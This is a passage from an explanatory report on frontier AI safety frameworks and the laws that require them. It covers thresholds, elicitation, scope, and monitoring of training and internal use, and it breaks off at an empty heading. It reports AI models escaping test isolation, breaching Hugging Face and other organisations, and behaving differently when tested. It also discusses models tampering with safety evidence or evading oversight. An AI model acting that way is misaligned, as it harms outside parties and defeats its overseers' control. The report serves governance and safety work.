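# Safety frameworks for frontier AI: what they should cover and how organisations put them into practice

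## What a safety framework is and why fast progress strains it

A safety framework is an AI developer's written procedure for finding, measuring and limiting the severe risks of its most capable models, and for deciding when work on a model may continue. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks cover a few very large harms, chiefly from chemical and biological weapons, serious cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own in dangerous ways. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that a minority also cover matters such as unlawful discrimination.

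Frameworks apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability at the time. The safety commitments that companies signed in Seoul in 2024, reproduced in the online AI policy archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), cover models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The threshold therefore rises as models improve. Laws usually set it by the amount of computation used in training.

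A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called model weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere and undo the training that made it refuse dangerous requests. Developers produce the weights in stages, one of which is the reinforcement learning run, where the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts the weights to favour behaviour that scored well. The developer's own staff and systems may use a model before it is released to the public, or without it ever being released, which is called internal deployment.

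Severe harm can come from misuse, where a person uses the model to do damage, or from loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. Anthropic (2023) made much the same distinction when it announced its first policy. The distinction matters in practice because a developer can fight misuse by monitoring and restricting users, but loss of control doesn't require a malicious user and can happen before anyone outside the organisation uses the model.

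### The conditional commitment

The core of a safety framework is a promise that if a model can do X, the developer will have safeguards Y in place before taking step Z, which might be public release, internal deployment or further training. Holden Karnofsky helped to develop this idea in 2023, and his paper for the Carnegie Endowment explains it at length. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives a useful example of how the parts work together, based on the fear that a chatbot could stand in for an expert adviser on weapons.

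The developer first sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. Here the threshold is that the model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Nobody can test this directly, so the developer starts with an inexpensive and much easier test, such as a set of chemistry and biology questions. If the model does worse than a person working without a leading language model, it is unlikely to replace a human expert, and the developer can proceed with its ordinary safeguards.

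Suppose instead that the model does well. A high score does not prove that the model is dangerous, because it may have memorised similar questions during training, and answering questions is much easier than coaching a novice through laboratory work. The developer can then pay for a slower study, in which volunteers without relevant expertise attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hard parts of weapon-making but use a harmless substitute. Some work with the model and a control group works without it. The testers also have to draw out the model's full abilities through better prompts, extra tools and further training. This is called elicitation, and doing it poorly can make a dangerous model look safe. Even good tests are imprecise, so the developer leaves a buffer by acting at an alert level, a result that suggests the threshold is near.

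If the volunteers with the model do clearly better and the result passes the alert level, the "then" half of the promise applies. The safeguards must reliably stop users from getting the dangerous advice, and the developer checks this by having a group, called a red team, try to break them. The weights must also be secure enough that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them.

In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, considers a very similar case and describes what the developer must do if one of these safeguards is missing. If users can still get help with a weapon, the developer must not deploy the model, even internally. If the weights could be stolen, the developer must secure them as well as it can and stop developing further models of that ability until its security improves. If both safeguards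 hold, deployment can continue, so medical researchers, for example, can use a model that knows a lot of biology.

Someone at the company has to judge what "substantial", "reliably" and "highly unlikely" mean. Even so, the conditional form is very attractive because people who expect catastrophe and people who think the worry is premature can both accept it. The burdensome part takes effect only if the dangerous ability appears. METR made this argument in 2023, on the condition that the tests are accurate enough.

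### From one company's policy to a legal duty

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September of that year, a week before METR published its own explanation, and credited METR's team with originating the approach. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. A system that only plays chess would be at the first level. Anthropic placed its models of the time at the second, for systems with early signs of dangerous abilities that were not yet useful to an attacker. The third was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy. Anthropic left the fourth undefined because it seemed too far off, but promised to write that level's safeguards before any model reached the third.

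OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Seoul commitments. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates among the signatories. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in France in early 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds the company had set.

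The number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to an update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 published policies, but six of the original 16 signatories are missing from it, months after the deadline they had promised to meet: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

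Since then, California and the European Union have turned parts of the voluntary promise into law. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the new requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published fuller documents as the compliance dates approached. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

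### What the documents contain

METR compared the 12 policies and found nine elements that recur. They make a fair map of what a framework has to settle.

| Element | What it settles | Policies with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Which abilities would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | How the company protects the weights from theft | 11 |
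| Deployment safeguards | How the company keeps users from a model's dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When the company will hold a model back because safeguards are not ready | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When the company will stop building for the same reason | 8 |
| Full elicitation | How testers avoid underestimating the model | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | When testing happens, and how often | 9 |
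| Accountability | Who oversees the policy, inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updating | How the company revises the policy | 12 |

Six companies have all nine elements in their frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Every company promises deployment safeguards, some form of oversight and later revision of its framework. The rarest elements are full elicitation of a model's capabilities and a condition for halting development. A conditional promise depends heavily on both. If a company doesn't make a serious effort at elicitation, its tests may never show that the promise's condition has been met, however capable the model is. And if the framework has no halting condition, the company doesn't have to do anything when the safeguards are late.

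The table shows whether an element is present but little about how strong it is. Two companies can both have thresholds and mean quite different things by them. OpenAI, for instance, has two levels in the version METR quotes. A model at the "High" level needs robust safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A model at the "Critical" level also needs the safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) complain in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies set their thresholds ad hoc and often rely on private tests, so outsiders struggle to tell whether a model has crossed one.

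### What the policies were for

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, has since described three aims behind the original idea. The first was to put pressure on companies, because a company that has publicly called a certain kind of model unsafe without a certain safeguard will work hard to have that safeguard ready, if only to avoid embarrassment. The second was to give regulators something to copy, since legislators can more easily require a practice that several developers already follow. Karnofsky also hoped for shared standards of evidence, with developers tying their tests to plausible routes to harm and common knowledge about whether models were becoming dangerous. By his account, a long voluntary pause was never a core aim, and the policies could do good without being ironclad.

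This recollection dates from 2026 and comes from someone who had just led the work on a less binding version of Anthropic's policy, so it is worth checking against what people wrote at the time. Much of it is consistent with what METR wrote in 2023. METR said that such policies would help developers decide which safeguards to build first and would give the world practice for later rules, but that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks. It also suggested an exception for a cautious developer with reckless rivals. If the developer had exhausted other means of stopping them, including lobbying hard for regulation, it might in some circumstances keep scaling, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that doing so was no longer safe.

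It was natural for outsiders to read developers' safety frameworks as promises to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the company's commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its 2023 policy. METR wrote that a policy might commit a developer to an indefinite pause if a model had the potential to cause human extinction.

The disagreement affects how to judge a framework. If its purpose is to create pressure, it succeeds when safeguards arrive sooner than they otherwise would have, even if the company never stops. A framework meant to act as a brake has been shown to work only if the company has actually stopped when its safeguards were late.

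### Why fast progress causes trouble

Whoever writes a safety framework must describe a dangerous ability before any model has it, decide how to test for it, and guess which safeguards will be enough. In September 2024, Karnofsky wrote in a Carnegie Endowment primer that the best models probably could not put catastrophic weapons within many more people's reach. But Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

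AI's cyberattack capabilities have also advanced quickly. OpenAI's April 2025 framework reserved its "Critical" level for threats with no ready precedent. According to the text quoted by Anterola and colleagues, one way for a model to reach that level was to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, sixteen months later OpenAI's Astra model was close to a critical cyber threshold and the company was rewriting the framework.

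Developers respond by revising their frameworks more often. Anthropic's version history shows three new versions of its policy taking effect in ten weeks, on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision keeps a framework current but makes it a weaker promise, because a company that can change a rule in a few weeks is not tightly bound by it.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. In the weapons example, the quick question set could show that a model was safe, but not that it was dangerous. Once every new model does well on it, the developer must rely on laboratory studies that take much longer, with the next model already in training. Bengio and colleagues call this saturation, meaning that scores bunch near the top and the test no longer distinguishes between models. They add that models have become more likely to recognise a test and behave differently in it. A reassuring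 result may therefore be misleading too.

The last difficulty is that a model can be dangerous before its public release. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A rule that applies only at public release would not cover such a case. METR's 2023 proposal covered theft of the weights and internal use, but 4 of the 12 policies in its later comparison had no condition for halting development.

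OpenAI has since moved its checks earlier. In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the work into three stages: containing models during research, testing and closely monitoring them in internal deployment, and guarding against both misuse and misbehaving models once the public has access. Step Z in the conditional promise can now be the next stretch of training, so a missed safeguard can delay the research itself. Under the older arrangement, it would usually have delayed only a product.

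## What the law requires a framework to contain

As of December 2026, four sets of rules require companies that train frontier models to have a safety framework, or soon will. The European Union's AI Act and California's law already apply. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois duty to have a framework starts a year later. All four require a company to set its own capability thresholds and write down how it will act on them. In the three states, the company also faces a penalty if it doesn't do what it wrote.

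### Who has to write one

In the EU, the duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, whatever the developer's revenue. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the details, and its Safety and Security chapter requires a written framework. A company that declines to sign the Code must show the European Commission that it complies with the Act in another adequate way.

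The American laws set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count, as well as the original training run. Only a "large frontier developer" needs a framework, meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that New York first used computation to define which developers were large, then adopted California's revenue test.

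A developer above the computation limit but below the revenue limit has lighter duties. It must publish a short report with each new model, tell the state about serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The main penalty clauses in New York and Illinois mention only large developers, so it is unclear what a smaller developer risks by ignoring these duties.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
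|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Revenue limit for the framework duty | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Publication of the framework | Summary where needed to assess or reduce risk; full text to the Commission | Full text, with redactions | Full text, with redactions | Full text, with redactions |
| Report on each new model | To the Commission, with a public summary where needed | Public | Public | Public, with machine-readable summaries |
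| Review of the framework | Every 12 months | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly, plus an outside audit |
| Framework duty starts | August 2025; Commission can enforce from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of yearly worldwide sales, or €15 million if higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

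The Illinois entries follow the bill as the state Senate passed it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same starting date for the framework and the audit.

The penalties differ far more than the duties do. In New York, the maximum penalty for a first violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the framework duty covers, and a smaller share for larger companies. The European maximum rises with the size of the company. New York's maximums were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster, but amendments cut them to $1 million and $3 million.

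### What the document has to cover

New York lists ten matters. The developer must describe how it:

- uses national and international standards and industry best practice;
- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses models against them;
- applies safeguards on the basis of those assessments;
- reviews the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
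- brings in third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- revises the framework;
- protects unreleased model weights;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- makes sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out;
- manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

Illinois has the same ten. In both states, "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share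 value doesn't count as damage.

Most of this overlaps with the nine elements that METR found in voluntary policies. But the ten matters don't include full elicitation of a model's capabilities, or any condition for halting deployment or development. A developer could therefore comply with New York's law using a framework that never requires it to halt either. The EU Code is stricter, because a signatory may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable, although it still writes its own criteria for "acceptable".

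The American laws also differ in wording. California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each matter, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's Department of Financial Services can add requirements, since the amended act gives it broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company that wants one document for all three states should therefore write to New York's standard.

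Developers may redact a published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In New York and Illinois, they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the removed text for five years. With each new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put these in the system card, the technical document that companies already publish at launch. A large developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, but the New York and Illinois laws do not prohibit changes that weaken the framework.

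Only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must see unredacted material. The auditor must judge whether the developer complied with the law and how good its internal controls are, but doesn't have to judge whether the thresholds were sensible.

### Turning a company policy into a legal document

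OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is a useful model of how to meet the requirements of two legal systems with one document. It is the company's official frontier AI framework in California and the public summary of a fuller Safety and Security Framework in the EU. OpenAI reserves the right to go beyond legal requirements in its older Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI carried over mainly its thresholds from the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. The third and highest tier for cyber offence, for instance, reuses that document's "Critical" test, which concerns exploiting unknown flaws without human help. The biological and chemical tiers also follow the older document. A model reaches the second tier if it meaningfully helps a novice with basic technical training create a known threat, and the third if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or can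 complete the engineering work itself. OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a release.

The legal document also has to cover subjects on which the company's plans are less developed. The EU Code requires signatories to address harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model to interfere in elections. OpenAI sets no tiers for this, describes its approach as exploratory and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release. It sets three tiers for loss of control but also calls these exploratory, except for the risks of AI self-improvement. For purely legal reasons, OpenAI also names the company responsible in each jurisdiction, with the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited overseeing systemic risk for EU purposes, and promises to consider every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs updating.

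The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The legal document includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Yet the two documents use largely the same capability tiers. OpenAI wrote these tiers with the larger harm in mind, and it is doubtful whether they would cover every model that could cause the smaller one. Another company copying this approach should recheck its thresholds after lowering its definition of harm. It should also count serious injuries, as the New York and Illinois laws do, because OpenAI's 50-person figure covers only deaths.

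New York and Illinois can penalise a large developer that fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework. A company that splits its promises between a legal document and an internal policy can argue that only those in the legal document are enforceable. Both states also forbid materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a false account of the internal policy could still break the law. But the legal document is the better place to start for anyone who wants to know what OpenAI is legally bound to do.

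### "Trust but verify" and the question of detail

California's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which a working group convened by the governor proposed an ethos of "trust but verify". Senator Scott Wiener, SB 53's sponsor, expanded the bill along those lines in July 2025, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

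According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), legislators who act early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Because companies have much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then check their claims. On this view, a framework is meant partly to inform later legislation.

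Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list choices California faces as it puts the law into practice, including which companies to cover, how to sort incident information and how detailed frameworks should be. Inspectors can verify compliance only if a framework is detailed enough. OpenAI, for instance, promises to apply "appropriate safety margins" and to make a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold. An inspector would struggle to show that the company had broken either promise.

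More detail also has drawbacks. Models may reach the top score on a test named in the framework within months, and a full description of safeguards could help an attacker. A company that faces a penalty for breaking its own framework also has a reason to promise less. The structure of the laws suggests using the framework to state the decision rule, who applies it and what follows from each result, and using the report on each new model to give the tests used and the scores that counted as a warning. The tests and warning scores can then change with every model, while the framework should rarely change.

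The general case for publication duties is that detailed rules cannot keep up with a technology that changes this quickly. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) argues for this reason that lawmakers should begin with mandatory transparency. Anthropic went through three versions of its policy in ten weeks, which supports his argument. A legislature that had written the company's 2023 thresholds into a statute would have had to amend it repeatedly.

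One objection is that companies still set their own standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, accepts that federal rules should draw on the laboratories' expertise but argues that those who may benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. It adds that developers have gone backwards on safety over the past year. Past events give some reason for this suspicion. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the tech industry lobbied to weaken SB 53 before it passed, and New York's legislators wrote in their act that some developers were not giving the public consistent and sufficient information.

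Bailey's argument is strong against putting particular tests and pass marks into law, but much weaker against a simple minimum, such as a duty to hold a model back until the safeguards in the company's own framework are ready, because that rule wouldn't go out of date when a better model appeared. Californian legislators introduced bills on 7 December 2026 that would go further. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that one of them would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been.

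### Enforcement so far

The European Commission has been able to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about incidents involving their models, in what Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the first enforcement test of the rules. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had said that Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

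Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So the Commission has not yet opened a formal investigation or imposed a fine.

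Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both breaches happened during testing. But people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act offers some support for this reading, since it requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. If the exemption prevails, European law will have a gap at the stage where these breaches occurred. A company shouldn't rely on the exemption when drafting its framework, because New York and Illinois expressly require the framework to cover internal use.

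### Federal law and pre-emption

Federal law could still displace the state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to legislate.

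New York amended its act three months after the order, and the governor of Illinois signed that state's law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Congress had not replaced these laws with a federal framework by then, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concluded that the three states had essentially created a national one. In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still treated federal policy as an open question.

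A developer should therefore comply with the state laws as they stand, though New York and Illinois have prepared for federal rules. New York's regulator may accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal standard in place of those the state requires, which would spare companies some duplicate work. Illinois has a similar provision, but its agency can recognise a federal standard only if that standard also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

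## Deciding which risks, models and activities to cover

The law sets a minimum scope, and each company has to decide how far to go beyond it. A short list of risks lets a developer study each one properly, but it leaves staff without instructions when harm comes from a risk that isn't on it. Covering more models and activities means more testing and monitoring.

### The risks that developers list

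The EU Code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) names much the same risks, but instead of loss of control it lists automated AI research and misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover less.

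| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Under study | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | As a source of loss of control |
| AI acting against its operators | Yes | Mostly under study | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No | Yes | Yes |

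"Under study" refers to what OpenAI calls Research Categories. The company works on tests for these but has not set thresholds.

Developers list automated AI research as a risk, though it isn't a harm in itself, because a model that speeds up AI research could bring on all the other dangers faster than anyone can prepare for them.

The most surprising gap is the limited coverage of cyberattacks in Anthropic's policy. The policy covers only the most extreme harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Its section on misaligned systems would cover an AI that sabotaged the company's safety research, but a break-in at an outside firm would count only if it made a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic's own models attacked three organisations during testing, so this looks like a poor choice of scope. New York's definition of catastrophic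 risk includes some cyberattacks, but Anthropic deals with legal requirements in separate documents, so a reader has to consult a second document to learn what the company has promised about them.

A company writing its first framework would do better to start with the EU Code's four risks, add automated AI research as a separate item, and give a written reason for anything it removes.

### Writing a threat model

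A threat model is a short account of how an AI model's abilities could lead to a particular harm. It should identify the actor, the pathway, the bottleneck that holds the actor back today, and the harm that would follow if the bottleneck disappeared. The bottleneck deserves the most attention because help with a step the actor could already manage adds little danger.

Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons has all four parts. The actor is a team with millions of dollars and staff who recently earned doctorates at leading universities. The bottleneck is that, to develop such a weapon today, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. The harm would be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses the threshold when it can substitute for that specialist.

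The same method works for cyberattacks. Suppose a criminal group has four skilled intruders who each need a month of work per victim, so the group can attack 48 organisations a year. The pathway is to choose a target, find a weakness, get in, spread through the network and disable systems until the victim pays. The group can buy software and stolen passwords, so skilled labour is the bottleneck. If a model did nine tenths of that labour, the same four people could attack 480 organisations a year, perhaps including enough hospitals and water companies to disrupt essential services across a country.

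The developer should therefore test whether the model can carry out a whole intrusion against a reasonably well-defended network with little human help. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber ability concerns the same bottleneck. A model that only wrote more convincing fraudulent emails wouldn't reach it, because the group would still be limited by its skilled members' time. The developer should also ask what would limit the group next. If collecting ransoms takes as long as breaking in, the number of attacks would not rise tenfold.

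The actor can also be the model itself. The pathway might then start in a test environment and run through a flaw in its isolation, and the bottleneck is the quality of the isolation and monitoring. OpenAI describes a particularly bad case, in which a model that has strong cyber skills and can work alone for long periods might get past the company's technical controls, which could leave OpenAI unable to track any other risk.

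### OpenAI's five criteria

A company can write more threat models than it can act on. OpenAI therefore sets thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal route from the model's ability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm reaches the framework's high bar for casualties or economic damage.
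- Net new: without frontier AI, an actor of that kind could not cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible could put it right after it begins.

A risk can fail these criteria for reasons that have little to do with its size. OpenAI treats nuclear weapons only as a Research Category, probably because the risk is hard to measure. Its legal framework says that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

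It is harder to decide whether a framework should cover persuasion. The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked it, and the top risk level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The 2025 version dropped persuasion, and did not make it a Research Category either. OpenAI said that many of the challenges needed society-wide solutions, that its product rules already banned political manipulation, and that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria.

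A popular chatbot that gradually shifted its users' political views in its owner's favour would be a plausible source of harm, and no earlier tool could hold a separate conversation with each of millions of people. The harm would be hard to measure, because a test can show whether one conversation changes one person's answer, but this harm would build up over many conversations and months. Damage to an election is also hard to express in deaths or dollars. The case most clearly fails the last criterion, since the harm is slow and people could in principle notice and correct it.

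Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts part of the reasoning behind that criterion, namely that people's ability to deal with a harm after it starts is a good reason to leave it out. But Mowshowitz objects that persuasion may be different, because people under its influence could be persuaded not to stop it. A sufficiently persuasive model could even convince its testers that it was not especially persuasive. More generally, Mowshowitz thinks it is a losing strategy to defend only against dangers that someone can describe in detail.

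A threshold that can stop a release or a training run needs a result that people can check. If a framework requires work to stop when a model becomes "too persuasive" but has no good test for this, managers will argue about every case and probably let most of them through. OpenAI's plan to rely on monitoring after release is reasonable for influence campaigns, because much of the danger depends on who uses the model and how many people they reach.

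But the reply doesn't work for a model that could sway the people who oversee it, because monitoring depends on their judgement. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI no longer lists persuasion even as a research subject. Google has set a critical level for harmful manipulation, so a developer can at least try to set one.

The five criteria are therefore a sensible way to choose which risks get thresholds that can halt work, but the framework should also include some risks that don't meet them. A slow or hard-to-measure harm can go on a watch list, with a named owner, a date for the next review and a statement of what evidence would lead the company to set a threshold. The framework can also require a new search for risks nobody has thought of whenever a model turns out to be much more capable than expected.

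### Which models to assess

A new frontier model needs a full assessment before its first release. It is less clear whether later versions need one, because developers update models often and most updates change little. Google reassesses an updated model if it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if the change could undermine the company's reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. To check for such changes, it compares versions on general tests after further training, and may run quick versions of its dangerous-capability tests. This saves a lot of work, but a general test can miss an improvement in one narrow skill, so the quick tests for each listed risk should be compulsory.

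A framework should also cover some models that aren't at the frontier. Laws define frontier models by training computation, but a small model trained on biological data could pose a greater biological risk than a much larger chatbot. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on these legal thresholds, and Google may check models behind the frontier to see whether they need a full assessment.

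If a company plans to publish a model's weights, it should test the model with its refusals trained away, which is the worst condition users could put it in, because it can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Google's framework lets it accept the security risk of a release if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. A company that makes this judgement should have to put it in writing before publication.

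New tools can change what a model can do even if its weights stay the same. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for cyber ability when given the right tools and access. Assessing Astra as a plain chatbot might have missed this. The framework should therefore treat the model, its tools and its permissions as one system, and count a new code-running tool or internet connection as a change that may require a new assessment.

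### Why training, testing and internal use belong in scope

Early frameworks concentrated on release. This makes sense for misuse, since terrorists can't get advice from an unreleased model, but much less sense for loss of control, because the most dangerous version of a model may exist only before release.

In cyber testing, for example, testers weaken a model's refusals and give it tools to find out everything it can do. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI says its models had reduced safeguards for this reason in the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. The models got round the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

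According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's internal monitoring at the time focused on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered its riskiest work. The monitoring did not cover all training and other use of models with tools. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

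OpenAI previously decided what to monitor partly by predicting what its models could do, an approach that fails when the prediction is wrong. It is safer to base the decision on what the model can access, and to monitor any run that lets a capable model execute code or use a network, whatever the company expects the model to do. OpenAI has moved some way towards this and now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model.

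Internal deployment carries different risks because a developer's staff may use a model to write code, run experiments and analyse safety tests. Anthropic warns that such a model could influence how the company trains later models, or tamper with the evidence used to judge their safety. The company's periodic risk reports must therefore cover an unreleased model that poses much greater risks of this kind than earlier models did. They must also cover any unreleased model that does large-scale research without human direction.

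Other frameworks are more lenient before release:

- Google makes safeguards against misuse a condition only for external deployment. For misalignment and automated AI research, it adds high-risk internal deployment but not further development. It counts cyberattack as misuse, so its rules do not make such safeguards a condition for continuing to train or test a model with dangerous cyber skills, though it says it applies safeguards during development where appropriate.
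- The only risk in OpenAI's main table that calls for safeguards against misalignment is cyberattack, as the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes. A model that gave every OpenAI researcher the equivalent of a skilled engineering assistant would need tighter security but, under that table, no protection against the model itself.

A company can cover every activity in its framework and still match the safeguards to the danger. This addresses the best argument for lighter internal rules, which is the burden they place on research. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used by the monitored work, and researchers run many small experiments that could hurt nobody. An experiment on a weak model with no network access might need only a log entry. A test that gives a frontier model hacking tools and removes its refusals needs stronger protection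 than an ordinary product release.

### A smaller developer

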